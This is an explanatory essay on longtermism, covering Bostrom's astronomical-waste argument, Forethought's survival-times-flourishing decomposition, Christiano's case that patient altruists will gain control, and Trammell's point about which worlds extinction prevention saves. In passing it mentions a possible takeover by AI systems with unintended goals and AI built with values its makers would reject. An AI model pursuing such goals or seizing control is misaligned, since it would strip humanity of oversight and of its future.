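# How the value of the long-term future depends on who shapes it, and whether lost potential is a guide to action

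## Potential value, expected value and the argument from astronomical waste

Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that the best things people can do now are those with the best effects on the far future. Many of its defenders conclude that people should work to prevent human extinction, because a civilisation that survives could last for a very long time and grow very large, so its destruction would be worse than any ordinary disaster. Since 2013 a number of writers have argued that how good that surviving civilisation would be depends on who makes its decisions. Most of them belong to or are close to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find out how to do the most good with the money and time they have. They worry that a civilisation could last for a billion years and spend them on things of little worth.

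In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes two ways to make the future go better. People can lower the chance of a catastrophe that leaves the future with roughly no value, or they can improve the futures in which no such catastrophe happens. The classic case for lowering the chance of catastrophe is the argument from astronomical waste, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. Some terms need defining first, because much of the later dispute is about which quantities Bostrom multiplied together.

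### Measuring a future against the best feasible one

*Potential value*, written V* in the formulas below, is the value of the best future that humanity could feasibly reach. *Expected value* is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. *Lost potential* is potential value minus the value that humanity reaches or can expect to reach.

*Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* plots the value of humanity at each moment against time, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. The area grows if the future is longer, or if each year in it is better or more populous. Recorded history covers about 5,000 years, but according to *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), humanity has over 200,000 years ahead of it if it lasts as long as a typical mammalian species, perhaps a billion if it lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable for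 humans, and trillions if it lasts until the last conventional stars form.

The value of one future relative to another is usually defined using gambles. According to *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, which summarises the essay *No Easy Eutopia*, a future X is twice as good as a future Y if a 50–50 gamble between X and extinction is exactly as good as Y for certain. By the same rule, a future has 10% of potential value if it is as good as a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future and a nine-in-ten chance of extinction. This measure is strange and conflicts with intuition. Someone who would refuse to swap a pleasant and lasting civilisation for that gamble has to rate the civilisation above 10%, however much larger or finer the best feasible future might be.

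With a scale in place, the expected value of the future breaks down into three factors:

Expected value = S × F × V*

S, for *survival*, is the probability that civilisation avoids a near-term catastrophe that would end its prospects. F, for *flourishing*, is the expected value of the future given survival, as a fraction of potential value. The decomposition comes from the *Supplement* (2025), a technical companion to MacAskill's essay. Forethought, a research organisation, published both.

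Value here means the difference that Earth-originating intelligent life makes to the universe, so its total extinction counts as zero. The expected value of the future is the probability that civilisation survives this century times the expected value if it does, plus the same product for the case in which it does not. The second term drops out because non-survival is worth about nothing by definition. Civilisation could also survive this century and perish in the next. If nearly all value lies in the far future, such short-lived futures add almost nothing, and the chance of lasting through the later centuries becomes a separate factor. Forethought assumes that nobody can now affect that chance and that it is the same whatever people do. That factor drops out too, because multiplying every option by the same constant does not change their ranking. Forethought also sets V* to 1, which leaves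 S × F. Putting V* back restores the scale of the value, which is the subject of Bostrom's argument.

Forethought defines the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th centile of a person's probability distribution over how valuable the future will be, not as the best future imaginable. Survival means that nothing has happened by 2100 to all but guarantee a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so it requires more than avoiding extinction. The margin is there because some disasters, such as a takeover by AI systems with goals that nobody intended, might leave a little value. If only a value of exactly zero counted as non-survival, almost all current work on long-term catastrophes would count as work on flourishing, which is not how anyone uses the words.

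Forethought's illustrative figures are an S of 80% and an F of 10%. Expected value is then 8% of potential value, and lost potential is the remaining 92%.

### How flourishing depends on who decides

F is an average over many possible futures. In each, someone or something controls the resources, such as a government, a firm, scattered independent settlements or a machine. A *share* is the fraction of the future's resources that a group controls. A *reasonable actor* is someone with power over the future who, given good conditions for reflection, would find out what is good and act on it. F therefore depends on the share that reasonable actors hold and on what everyone else does with the rest.

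The relation is simplest on a *linear view*, a moral view or preference on which twice the resources produce twice the value. Let *a* be the share of reasonable actors, and suppose that they get as much value out of each unit of resources as anyone could. Let *b* be the value that the others get out of a unit, as a fraction of that maximum. Then, given survival,

F = a + (1 − a) × b

The value of *b* can be anything up to 1, and it can be negative if the others create bad things, such as large-scale suffering. A few values show how much depends on it.

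| Share of reasonable actors | F if the others produce nothing of value (b = 0) | F if the others do half as well (b = 0.5) | F if the others do some harm (b = −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.505 | −0.089 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

If the others do half as well as possible, it makes little difference to the value of the future whether reasonable actors hold 1% or 10%. But the future is worth ten times as much with the larger share if the others produce nothing. Estimating the future's value therefore requires estimating both the share reasonable actors hold and how well the others do, and people who agree about one may disagree widely about the other.

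This simple sum can fail for two reasons. On a *bounded view*, the value of a future cannot exceed some ceiling, and a small group with a small share of a very large universe might come close to that ceiling on its own. *Moral trade* is an exchange between people with different values that makes the world better according to each person's values. If reasonable actors can give the others something they want, and the others use their resources better in return, *b* rises while the shares stay the same.

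There is also disagreement about what "reasonable" means. *Why might the future be good?*, a post on AI researcher Paul Christiano's blog Rational Altruist, contrasts two stories about why things might turn out well. In the first, some people in the future have altruistic values broadly similar to the writer's own and use their influence to create a rich and valuable world. On that story, being reasonable means sharing the speaker's values. The second story doesn't require altruists. People whose lives have moral value want the best for themselves, and by bargaining with one another they create a world that is good to live in. Here, being reasonable means cooperating. *No Easy Eutopia* suggests a third reading. Its summary describes the near-best future as a narrow target that a society will very probably miss unless some beings in it try hard to find out what is best and then act on what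 they find. On this account, a reasonable person is one who reflects on what is best, and that reflection may lead to values that nobody holds today. The definition of a reasonable actor given above follows this third reading.

These readings give different numbers. On a strict reading of the altruists' story, the share is small, because very few people hold the same detailed values as any one person. On the cooperative reading the share is large, because many more people are willing to bargain, but the assumption that reasonable actors get full value from their resources then looks doubtful. A bargain serves the people who make it, so it produces everything worth having only if what they want for themselves roughly matches what is good. Christiano's post explicitly assumes this match, taking the writer's values to be "roughly aligned" with the aggregate preferences of the people who bargain.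 The reading based on reflection is uncertain for a different reason, which is that nobody knows whether careful people who begin far apart would end up with the same values.

### Bostrom's count of lost lives

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), the paper that made the value of the long-term future an active topic of discussion, contains none of this. Bostrom starts from the fact that the universe's usable energy is running down, as stars heat empty space and energy disappears into black holes, whether or not anyone is there to use it. An advanced civilisation could have used that energy to support people, so every year without one has an opportunity cost, which Bostrom counts in lives.

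He takes as his region the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, with about 10¹³ stars. Using advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation might extract from each star enough power for 10⁴² computing operations per second. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer. Multiplying the stars by the operations and dividing by the needs of one brain gives

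10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

simulated human minds at any one time. If each of them lives for about a century, a century's delay in settling the supercluster costs 10³⁸ human lives, or about 10²⁹ for every second.

The calculation assumes that a computer can host a person, which many readers will doubt, so Bostrom also gives a figfor biological humans. If each star supported 10¹⁰ of them, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and a second of delay would still forfeit more than ten trillion lives. He also mentions a far higher estimate, by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, of at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century. Bostrom declines to use it as a lower bound because it assumes that a civilisation could put all the lost entropy to productive use, and no known technology comes remotely near that. His own two estimates differ by fifteen orders of magnitude, but he thinks this matters little because the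 argument depends only on the numbers being huge.

Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters far more than speeding up progress, although his argument seems at first to favour speed. He defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. If each second of delay means trillions fewer lives, then speeding up technology or economic growth even slightly would seem to do more good than practically anything else. But galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could shift the start of colonisation by years or decades at most. Delay would therefore lose only a small part of the future, whereas a civilisation that destroys itself loses all of it. Bostrom calculates that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

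Bostrom does not print the sum behind that figure, but a simple one reproduces it. Suppose the resources would last for a billion years and run down at an even rate, and let P be the probability that colonisation eventually takes place. A policy that raises P by 0.01 and causes a delay of *d* years leaves expected value where it was if

(P + 0.01) × (10⁹ − d) = P × 10⁹

which gives d = 10⁷ ÷ (P + 0.01). A probability cannot exceed 1, so the break-even delay is at least ten million years. The number of lives per year has vanished from the equation. It multiplies both sides, and so the preference for safety over speed holds equally for 10³⁸ lives per century and for 10²³.

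Bostrom concludes that for a standard utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", and that maximising expected utility simplifies to minimising existential risk. He thinks the argument applies well beyond utilitarians. It works for someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty, as long as they neither give one individual's welfare less weight because many others exist nor discount what happens later merely because it is later. These conditions can be relaxed slightly. Someone who values diversity, which may increase less with each additional person, will reach a similar conclusion if a significant part of what they value still adds up across people.

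Safety clearly ranks above speed on views that count people who might never exist, but the ranking is less clear for a person-affecting utilitarian, whose obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist in any case. She does not count it as a loss if trillions of possible people are never born. For her, extinction would cut an average of, say, 40 years from each of the roughly six billion lives of 2003, a disaster in the same broad range as world poverty and disease. Bostrom adds that if there is even a 1% chance that some people now alive will live long enough, through some breakthrough against ageing, to enjoy the resources of the supercluster, the stakes for them may be astronomical as well. But the person-affecting utilitarian then also has a strong reason to want speed, since slow progress means that she and everyone she is concerned with will die of old age first. She has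 to weigh that danger against the danger of extinction.

### The rule of 2013 and what it takes for granted

Ten years later, in 2013, Bostrom restated the case in a form that became better known than the original. He argued that, even on the most conservative assumptions, reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives. A millionth of a percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, so the claim requires a future of at least 10¹⁶ lives. A constant population of one billion, with each person living for a century, would reach that total over the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable, without settling space or creating simulated minds.

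From this he drew a rule of thumb, Maxipok, for people who act out of impersonal concern for humanity: maximise the probability of an "OK" outcome, meaning any outcome without existential catastrophe. He had proposed it as early as 2002, and it has since become the standard statement of the view, including among opponents. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, for example, quotes it before arguing against it.

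Maxipok sorts futures into two bins. A future either avoids existential catastrophe or it does not, and nothing in the rule separates a barely acceptable outcome from a magnificent one. Thomas Sittler gives the arithmetic behind such reasoning a deliberately unflattering name. In Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, the "trivial model" is

V = (1 − R) × A

where A is the value of humanity reaching its full potential and R is the total risk that it fails to. Since A is immense, any small cut in R looks better than everything else. The model makes no allowance for partial success. A civilisation that lasts for a thousand centuries and then dies has not reached its full potential, but it is clearly better than nothing, and the equation has no place for it.

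The argument from astronomical waste leaves out the F in S × F × V*. Raising the probability of survival by ΔS adds ΔS × F × V* to the expected value of the future. Treating that gain as ΔS × V* assumes that F is 1 or close to it, meaning that a surviving civilisation realises much of its potential. Bostrom did make an assumption about quality in 2003, which was that future lives would be worth living. He called this assumption weak, and it is, because it implies only that F is positive. A supercluster full of lives barely worth living would satisfy it, but might have only a tiny fraction of the value that the same resources could have produced.

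If this premise is false, the choice between safety and speed doesn't change, because a low F shrinks the loss from delay and the loss from extinction by the same proportion, leaving the break-even delay unchanged. The figure of a hundred million lives is also fairly robust, because it is based on ordinary people living on one planet and doesn't assume that they use the cosmos well. The premise does, however, support the step from "reducing existential risk is enormously valuable" to "reducing existential risk is the thing to do". If F is already near its ceiling, or nobody can change it, raising S is the only way to improve the long-term future. If F is low and people can change it, Maxipok leaves out the whole class of actions that would raise it.

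Bostrom recognised this condition himself. In a 2013 reply to a critic, he wrote that the concept of existential risk is more useful the more sharply the likely futures divide into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they are spread evenly between. He also pointed out that his definition covers more than extinction. It includes a civilisation permanently stuck in a radically inferior state, so his concept already covered some of what falls under a low F. This is a fair defence, but it leaves unclear what counts as "drastically" reducing potential. Losing 90% of potential value sounds drastic, yet Forethought's definition counts a future with the remaining 10% as survival, by a wide margin. Sittler complains with some justice that "existential risk" combines several different things: early extinction, a low or negative quality of life, and a population that stays small because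 it never leaves the Earth.

He also objects that the value of getting through this century depends on the risk in the centuries after it. If the risk of extinction is 1% in every century, civilisation can expect to last another 99 centuries, far less than the billions of years in Bostrom's argument. If the risk is 50%, it can expect to last only one more. Nor does a high risk make reducing it more valuable. Using a model by the philosopher Toby Ord, Sittler shows that halving this century's risk adds half a century to the expected duration of civilisation, whatever the level of risk. When the risk is low, each percentage point removed adds more time, but halving the risk removes fewer points, and the two effects cancel exactly.

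The astronomical numbers return if risk falls later. In one of Sittler's examples, the risk is 10% per century for a thousand years and 0.1% ever after, perhaps because humanity has by then survived the invention of every dangerous technology or spread to settlements too far apart for one disaster to destroy them all. Halving this century's risk then adds about 19.5 centuries, some forty times as much as under constant risk, and it would add far more if the later risk were lower still. Forethought's derivation divides out this factor as a constant. That doesn't matter for comparisons between long-term projects, since the constant affects them all equally, but it does matter for estimates of how many lives are at stake.

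### Delay as a fraction of the total

Large absolute numbers make it hard to see what matters in Bostrom's argument. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry in the reference pages of the discussion site LessWrong, the energy lost in any given year could have powered a civilisation like the present one for many billions of years. Whether that loss is as urgent as it sounds depends on how much energy is left.

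Christiano (2013), in *Astronomical waste*, a short note on the same blog, therefore asks what fraction of the accessible value disappears each year, and answers that it is at most about one part in ten billion. The universe is roughly ten billion years old. If cosmic processes destroyed value much faster than his estimate, most of it would have gone long ago, and it would be a remarkable coincidence for humanity to appear in the brief period before the rest followed. So one should expect a slow rate even before looking at any astronomical data. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, a topic page that sets out Christiano's argument, the effects of the accessible universe's finite size, its expansion and the burning down of its stars all seem slow enough to fit the estimate.

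A decade of delay loses about a billionth of attainable value. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade carries an expected loss of a thousandth, which is a million times as much. Christiano's rate is also an independent check on Bostrom's estimate. At one part in ten billion a year, a loss of one percentage point takes a hundred million years to build up, which is consistent with Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million". Christiano reaches the same ranking as Bostrom, but without any assumptions about nanotechnology, simulated minds or the number of people per star.

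His version also has a practical implication. The EA Forum page argues that, since new technologies account for most existential risk, developing them faster will itself raise or lower that risk, and any such effect will far outweigh the value of reaching the stars sooner. Someone who wants to speed up progress for the sake of the far future therefore has to show that doing so makes catastrophe less likely.

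The phrase "astronomical waste" has since changed meaning. Bostrom coined it for the value lost through delay, which he and Christiano found to be comparatively small. Later writers who appeal to astronomical waste in support of longtermism typically mean the value lost if expansion into space never happens or goes wrong. Christiano's fractions can also measure the loss from an expansion that goes wrong. Suppose reasonable actors end up with half of the future's resources and everyone else makes nothing of value out of the other half. On a linear view, half of potential value is lost. Delay alone, at one part in ten billion a year, would take about five billion years to cause the same loss.

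## Will altruists come to control more of the future?

If only reasonable actors use their resources for anything valuable, the value of the future depends entirely on the share of resources they hold. Christiano's 2013 post *Why might the future be good?* gives a reason to expect that share to grow. People who care about the distant future save for it while others spend, so over enough time the savers end up owning nearly everything. Christiano thinks that most of what the savers want will be altruistic. A reply paper from 2024 and a Forethought essay from 2025 both dispute this, and Forethought also doubts that the savers will have enough time.

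### Bargainers and altruists

Christiano describes two ways the future might turn out well, through bargaining or through the influence of altruists, and they imply different priorities today. Someone who relies on bargaining should help society run smoothly, with effective governments, efficient markets and people who know what makes them happy. Relying on altruists is instead a reason to try to change what future people value, strengthen those who already have the right values and equip them to succeed.

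Which picture matters more depends on how much influence altruists will have, and on how much more good they do with a unit of resources than other people. Christiano thinks they do much more, for two reasons, though he calls his answer "mostly vague hand-waving". First, on his roughly linear view, the number of happy people matters a great deal, and self-interested people might make themselves comfortable without wanting to fill the world with as many others as it could support. Second, self-interested people have little reason to ensure that later generations can be happy. Most resources might go to machines that experience nothing, or to minds that crave survival but feel no joy, and self-interest wouldn't lead such minds to change themselves.

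Christiano concludes that altruists would be responsible for most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. This requires a unit of resources to produce more than 99 times as much value in altruists' hands as in anyone else's. That ratio is believable if other people leave most of the universe empty or fill it with unfeeling machines, but it is far too high if productive minds tend to be happy. Christiano doubts that productive minds tend to be happy, though he accepts that his analysis may not apply to people who think productive lives are valuable in themselves.

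He expects altruism to gain ground, so he is more concerned with keeping the future free of disruptions than with promoting it. If he thought altruism was unlikely to win, he would work on changing that. A few months later, in *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) argued that changing society's long-term values would not be a particularly desirable goal even if it were possible.

### The argument from patience

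A common fear is that evolution, given more time, will strip away altruism and leave only self-interest. Christiano thinks this is a mistake. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reasons to survive, gather resources and defend them as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. The altruist can acquire first and do good later. Selection therefore doesn't favour one of them over the other, but it does favour people who plan for the far future over people who don't. The argument has four steps:

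1. People who care about the far future save and invest more than people who don't, whatever they want the resources for.
2. Their share of all resources therefore grows.
3. They, or successors with the same values, keep hold of those resources for long enough to own most of them.
4. What they want for the far future is close to what altruists want.

Saving is the clearest case, but Christiano expects something similar with family size and politics. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and people who care what government looks like in a century will use their political influence to shape it rather than to win today.

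An invented example shows how long this might take. Patient people own 1% of all wealth and everyone else owns 99%. Both groups earn 5% a year. The patient reinvest all their earnings, so their wealth grows by 5% a year. The others spend two-fifths of their earnings and reinvest the rest, so theirs grows by 3%. After *t* years, the ratio of patient wealth to other wealth is

(1 ÷ 99) × (1.05 ÷ 1.03)ᵗ

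and the patient own half of everything when the ratio reaches 1. That happens at *t* = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.05 ÷ 1.03), or about 239 years. The time depends heavily on how much the others save:

| Share of earnings the others reinvest | Growth of the others' wealth per year | Patient group's share after 100 years | Years until the patient own half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 2.6% | 480 |
| 60% | 3% | 6.5% | 239 |
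| 20% | 1% | 33% | 118 |

In the middle case, everyone else owns less than one part in two million after a thousand years. Christiano also looks a thousand years ahead, and predicts that the most influential people then will be those who cared about that date in advance.

History hasn't looked like this, and Christiano offers two explanations. Animals, including humans, seldom work backwards from a distant goal, so selection has favoured creatures that multiply and gather resources out of short-sighted drives. Humans also can't copy their values reliably. Children grow up with their own values, and a foundation that wants to last for generations has to hire staff, whose values slowly displace the founder's. The economics paper *Evolution of time preference by natural selection* (1994) suggests how little patience biological selection might produce. Assuming that no mutation in time preferences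 could now spread, it derives a long-term real interest rate of about 2% a year, enough to halve the weight of a benefit with each generation. Christiano expects selection to favour much more patience once people can build organisations or machines that plan far ahead and pass on their values unchanged.

A commenter on the post asked why anyone should expect such systems to arrive before values have changed, and whether they could compete with less careful rivals. Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence and that he hadn't addressed this. He put the probability that people would handle it above 50%, but not as high as 90%.

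### What the savers need

The worked example leaves out wages, which give people who save nothing an income every year. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain how wages have limited inherited fortunes. Extra machinery is worth less when there are too few workers to use it, so as the rich accumulate capital, the return on capital falls and wages rise. If AI and robots could do all the work, this correction would stop and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. Control of the future would then go to the people who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. Returns might also be far higher than 5%. At Trammell and Patel's illustrative rate of 100% a year, the patient group in the middle case above would own half of everything after 21 years.

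These results depend on strong assumptions. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply named after the economist Thomas Piketty's theory of ever-growing inequality, gives two conditions under which labour's share of income could vanish. Either machines must be perfectly interchangeable with workers at every task, or the return on capital must exceed depreciation plus what savers demand for waiting, however much capital there is. Governments could also stop patient people's wealth from outgrowing everyone else's through a progressive tax on capital or a minimum spending rate, both of which Trammell and Patel discuss.

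The condition about risk is hard for some altruists to meet. Under Trammell and Patel's assumptions, the investors who come to own almost everything follow something close to the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and so avoids bets that could lead to ruin. An altruist with a linear view has a reason to maximise expected wealth instead, which means accepting bets the Kelly rule forbids. This strategy occasionally wins an enormous amount and otherwise loses nearly everything. Altruists are therefore most likely to keep their wealth if they invest as though each additional unit of resources mattered less than the one before.

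Altruists may not save more than other people, since many see urgent needs now. In *A New Age of Trillionaire Philanthropy Is Coming. Democracies Should Be Wary*, McKey (2025) describes Bill Gates's plan for his foundation to spend $200 billion over two decades and close by 2045. A fund that closes this way is deliberately giving up any share of the distant future.

Donors who take the far future seriously disagree about how fast to give. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that a philanthropist's investments might grow ten to a hundred times over. They make a case for spending most of the money during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve AI, rather than before it. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, replied in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*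 that a large donor should give 30–50% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, compared with MacAskill's draft estimate of 5%. One of Manifund's reasons is that future donors have already invested in AI, so the total pool of charitable money will grow faster than AI investments do. Who else holds these investments also matters for the selection argument, because an altruist who buys the same assets as everyone else gets richer without gaining a larger share of total wealth.

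### What patient people want

Even if patient people come to control the future, it will go well only if their aims are good. Christiano observes that people tend to think about the far future in a more public-spirited way than about their own affairs, and that most would want to improve their values through reflection before anyone made those values permanent. People who care especially about their family or nation rarely want to spend a large fraction of civilisation's resources on themselves, and wanting one group to flourish is not so different from wanting people in general to flourish. He warns that his evidence comes mostly from academics and intellectuals, who may be unrepresentative.

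Judging by his own values, Christiano expects a mixture of humanity's long-term interests to be worse than those values by "perhaps a factor of 10, probably not a factor of 1000", if bargaining succeeds. He calls this modest, but a factor of 10 corresponds to an F of about 10%, the figure Forethought uses to illustrate how much value is at stake beyond survival, so his optimism and Forethought's concern are compatible with the same estimate.

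Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, denies that patient people can be relied on to share Christiano's values at all. Religious fanatics, Nazis, Maoists and ultra-nationalists also have a vision of the long-term future and work hard for it. To show what difference they make, he uses the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, which describes how the sizes of groups in a population change:

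dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is a group's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the average rate across all groups. A group's share grows when the group spreads faster than average. Crawford starts with two groups, altruists who care about the far future and people who don't. If the altruists keep a constant advantage, however small, their share approaches 100%. If they start at 1% and spread at a rate of 1.5 while the rest spread at 1, they reach 10% in about five steps and 60% in about ten. If their rate is only 1.1, they need about 17 steps to reach 5%. (Crawford's text gives seven, which doesn't fit his equation.) A step could be a year or a decade, depending on how quickly one thinks values spread.

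He then adds fanatics, who start at 0.2% of the population but spread at a rate of 1.8. The altruists' share rises to just over 20% and then falls, while the fanatics' share keeps growing. According to the equation, the altruists peak after about eight steps, when fanatics already make up about half of the population.

Crawford accepts that no fanatical group is likely to outpace altruists indefinitely, but he thinks it equally implausible that altruists will always outpace every fanatical group. One of his examples favours Christiano. Ten fanatical groups make up 95% of the population and take turns spreading at a rate of 2, while the other nine spread at 0.8. Altruists start at 5% and spread at a steady 1.5. At every moment some fanatical group is spreading faster than the altruists, but each fanatical group averages only 0.92, so the altruists eventually outnumber them. The result therefore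 depends on average rates over the long run, which nobody knows how to estimate. Careful, impartial concern for others may appeal to more people in peaceful and prosperous times, but fanatical ideologies have often spread quickly through fear and crisis.

Selection might also favour patient organisations whose aims no living person shares. *Long Views Are Coming*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests creating organisations with long-term views by freeing them from tight human control and exposing them to selection that rewards such views. The writer is somewhat hesitant about powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of people alive at the time, but fears that people will otherwise always neglect the future.

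Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that selfish people can also be patient. Someone may care as much about their own welfare in a thousand years as about their welfare today, and save accordingly. Christiano predicts that preferences about "what happens to me" will die off, at least on a narrow conception of personal identity. That prediction is much less secure if people can extend their lives indefinitely.

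### Whether influence follows, and whether it helps

A movement's power depends on more than its size. Altruists may understand the world better and find it easier to cooperate, but fanatics are more willing to seize power ruthlessly and silence opponents. Crawford also argues that altruists may have less influence on the future than people who hardly think about it. Altruists are more aware of how much is at stake, how little they can predict and how likely they are to change their minds about what is good, so they hesitate before taking drastic or irreversible steps. People with short-term aims may take such steps with little thought. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

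The example shows that impatient people can affect the far future, but not that they can control it. A reckless decision doesn't grow the way invested wealth does, and whoever holds the resources later can often reverse it, as the United States did when it rejoined the agreement in 2021. Crawford's objection is much stronger for decisions that nobody can undo, and if those come early, boldness may matter more than patience.

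Altruists with complete control could still fail. They might build powerful AI systems that don't share their values, or systems that share values the altruists would reject after more reflection. They might also come into conflict with aliens. Fanatics could fail at their aims too, but Crawford doesn't think the two cases are symmetrical, because a future can go badly in far more ways than it can go well.

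Crawford concludes that there is no principled way to assign a precise probability to a good future. The claim he disputes is somewhat stronger than Christiano's, which was about a median expectation, not a near certainty. Even so, Crawford's model shows that the growing influence of patient people, which Christiano called one of the "most solid features of an uncertain future", is a poor guide to which patient people will win.

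### Abundance and what billionaires give

Altruism might also gain ground without any change in who owns what. Most people have both selfish and altruistic wants, and selfish wants are usually easier to satisfy. As people get richer, they might therefore spend a growing part of their money on others. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the collected edition of its essays, represents such a person with the utility function

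U(x, y) = f(x) + y

where *x* is what the person spends on themselves and *y* is what they spend on altruistic ends. Each additional unit of *x* adds less utility than the one before, while each unit of *y* always adds the same amount. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that f(x) is a million times the natural logarithm of *x*, with both amounts in dollars. The person then spends their first million on themselves, because up to that point another dollar of *x* adds more utility than a dollar of *y*. Everything after that goes to altruistic ends. Someone with $2 million gives half of it away, and someone with $1 billion gives 99.9%. Forethought expects the people who decide how society goes after the arrival of advanced AI to be millions or even billions of times richer than people today. Even a weak altruistic preference could then direct nearly all of their resources.

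Present-day billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year, assuming a 5% real return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of that income. Across the whole population, wealth correlates very little with the proportion that people give, and within rich countries the correlation may even be negative. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that even vastly greater wealth won't significantly raise the fraction that people spend on altruistic ends.

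The $50 billion figure for billionaires' giving is a rough estimate. People with more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires own about a quarter of that group's wealth. If billionaires gave in proportion to their wealth, they gave between $40 billion and $50 billion.

The 6% is also a share of billionaires' income, not of their spending. They probably reinvest most of what they earn, and Forethought estimates that philanthropy makes up perhaps 20–50% of what they spend. If so, they spend between $100 billion and $250 billion a year in total and reinvest at least $550 billion of the assumed $800 billion. We can't tell from these figures what they or their heirs will eventually do with the money they accumulate. A patient altruist who planned to give everything away in a century might also give very little today. The low rate of giving is therefore weaker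 evidence against altruism than it first appears, though few billionaires are likely to have such a plan.

Forethought's deeper objection is that as people get richer, they will spend more of their wealth on whichever wants are hardest to satisfy, and these needn't be altruistic. This objection doesn't depend on how billionaires behave now. A selfish person might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. Others might collect galaxies, build ever more shrines to themselves or compete to own larger works of art than their rivals. A person devoted to an ideology might want to spread it without limit. In the utility function above, f(x) would then never flatten out, and getting richer would give such people no reason to turn to altruism. Advanced technology would also give people many more ways to spend money on themselves.

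Forethought still thinks that abundance will raise the share of resources that people spend altruistically, because few people today want things on a cosmic scale and altruists are unusually likely to. Its rough guess is that altruists are about ten times as common among people with approximately linear preferences of any kind as in the whole population. If 1% of people were altruists, they would make up about 10% of the people who still want more once everyone is rich. Even then, on a linear view, the future would lose 90% of its potential value if nobody else produced anything of value. This estimate does not cover whether these altruists would agree with one another about what is good, or whether they could trade with everyone else.

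### Whether patience pays in time

Selection for patience takes time, and the most important decisions about the future may come soon. Forethought argues that if people make these decisions early and the results persist, patient values won't have time to become dominant. In the middle case of the worked example, the patient group starts with 1% of wealth and would hold only about 1.6% after 25 years and 6.5% after a century.

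Faster economic growth would not necessarily help the patient group. To go from 1% to half of all wealth, the group must increase its wealth relative to everyone else's 99-fold before the decisions are made, however fast the economy grows. Returns of 100% a year would shorten the wait from 239 years to 21, but the AI advances that made such returns possible might also bring the decisions forward to within a few years. Patient people might not need to wait that long if they could buy control of the distant future from people who care only about the present. This would require secure property rights and enforceable agreements before the decisions were made, as well as sellers who don't want the distant future for themselves.

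## Which futures does preventing extinction save, and are they good?

Whoever controls the future determines how good it is, and may also determine whether humanity survives. Careful and considerate people are less likely to wipe themselves out, and they would probably also make better use of the future if they survived. The worlds most at risk of extinction may therefore be those whose futures would be least valuable. Trammell (2018) pointed out in *Which World Gets Saved* that averting a catastrophe makes a difference only in the worlds where it would otherwise have happened. The benefit is the value of the future in those worlds, which could be far below the average across all worlds. MacAskill and Ord both told Trammell that this was a good point and that they had not thought of it.

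### A careful world and a careless one

In an invented example, the world is equally likely to be careful or careless, and its potential value is 100 either way. A project removes a tenth of the extinction risk in either case.

| | Careful world | Careless world |
|---|---|---|
| F, the fraction of potential value achieved if civilisation survives | 50% | 2% |
| Risk of extinction | 1% | 40% |
| Risk that the project removes | 0.1 percentage points | 4 percentage points |
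| Gain in expected value | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The expected gain is the average of the last row, 0.065. Multiplying the average risk removed, 2.05 percentage points, by the average value of the two futures, 26, gives 0.533, about eight times the correct figure.

The shortcut fails because almost 98% of the extinctions the project averts would have happened in the careless world, so the average future it saves is worth about 3.2, not 26. In the formula S × F × V*, the project raises S from 79.5% to about 81.6%, but it also lowers F from 31.9% to 31.2% because most of the extra survivors are careless.

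The project can do harm even if the future is good on average. Suppose the careless world would create more suffering than happiness, giving it an F of −2%. The two futures are still worth 24 on average, but the project now adds 0.05 in the careful world and subtracts 0.08 in the careless one, for an expected loss of 0.015.

### Asteroids, wars and accidents

Trammell's own example concerns human psychology. Violence may keep declining until people live in permanent peace, or some amount of rage may always remain and keep producing wars and mass torture. If the future is very good in the first case and very bad in the second, then a world war that ends civilisation would be more likely to cut short a bad future than a good one. Someone who thought peace more likely could therefore be optimistic about the future and still oppose the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear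 danger, because the worlds it saves are disproportionately violent.

An asteroid, by contrast, threatens peaceful and violent people alike. Suppose an asteroid added three percentage points to the extinction risk in each of the two worlds above, and a second project removed 2.05 of those points. That project would gain the full 0.533 and, per unit of risk removed, would be worth about eight times as much as the original project.

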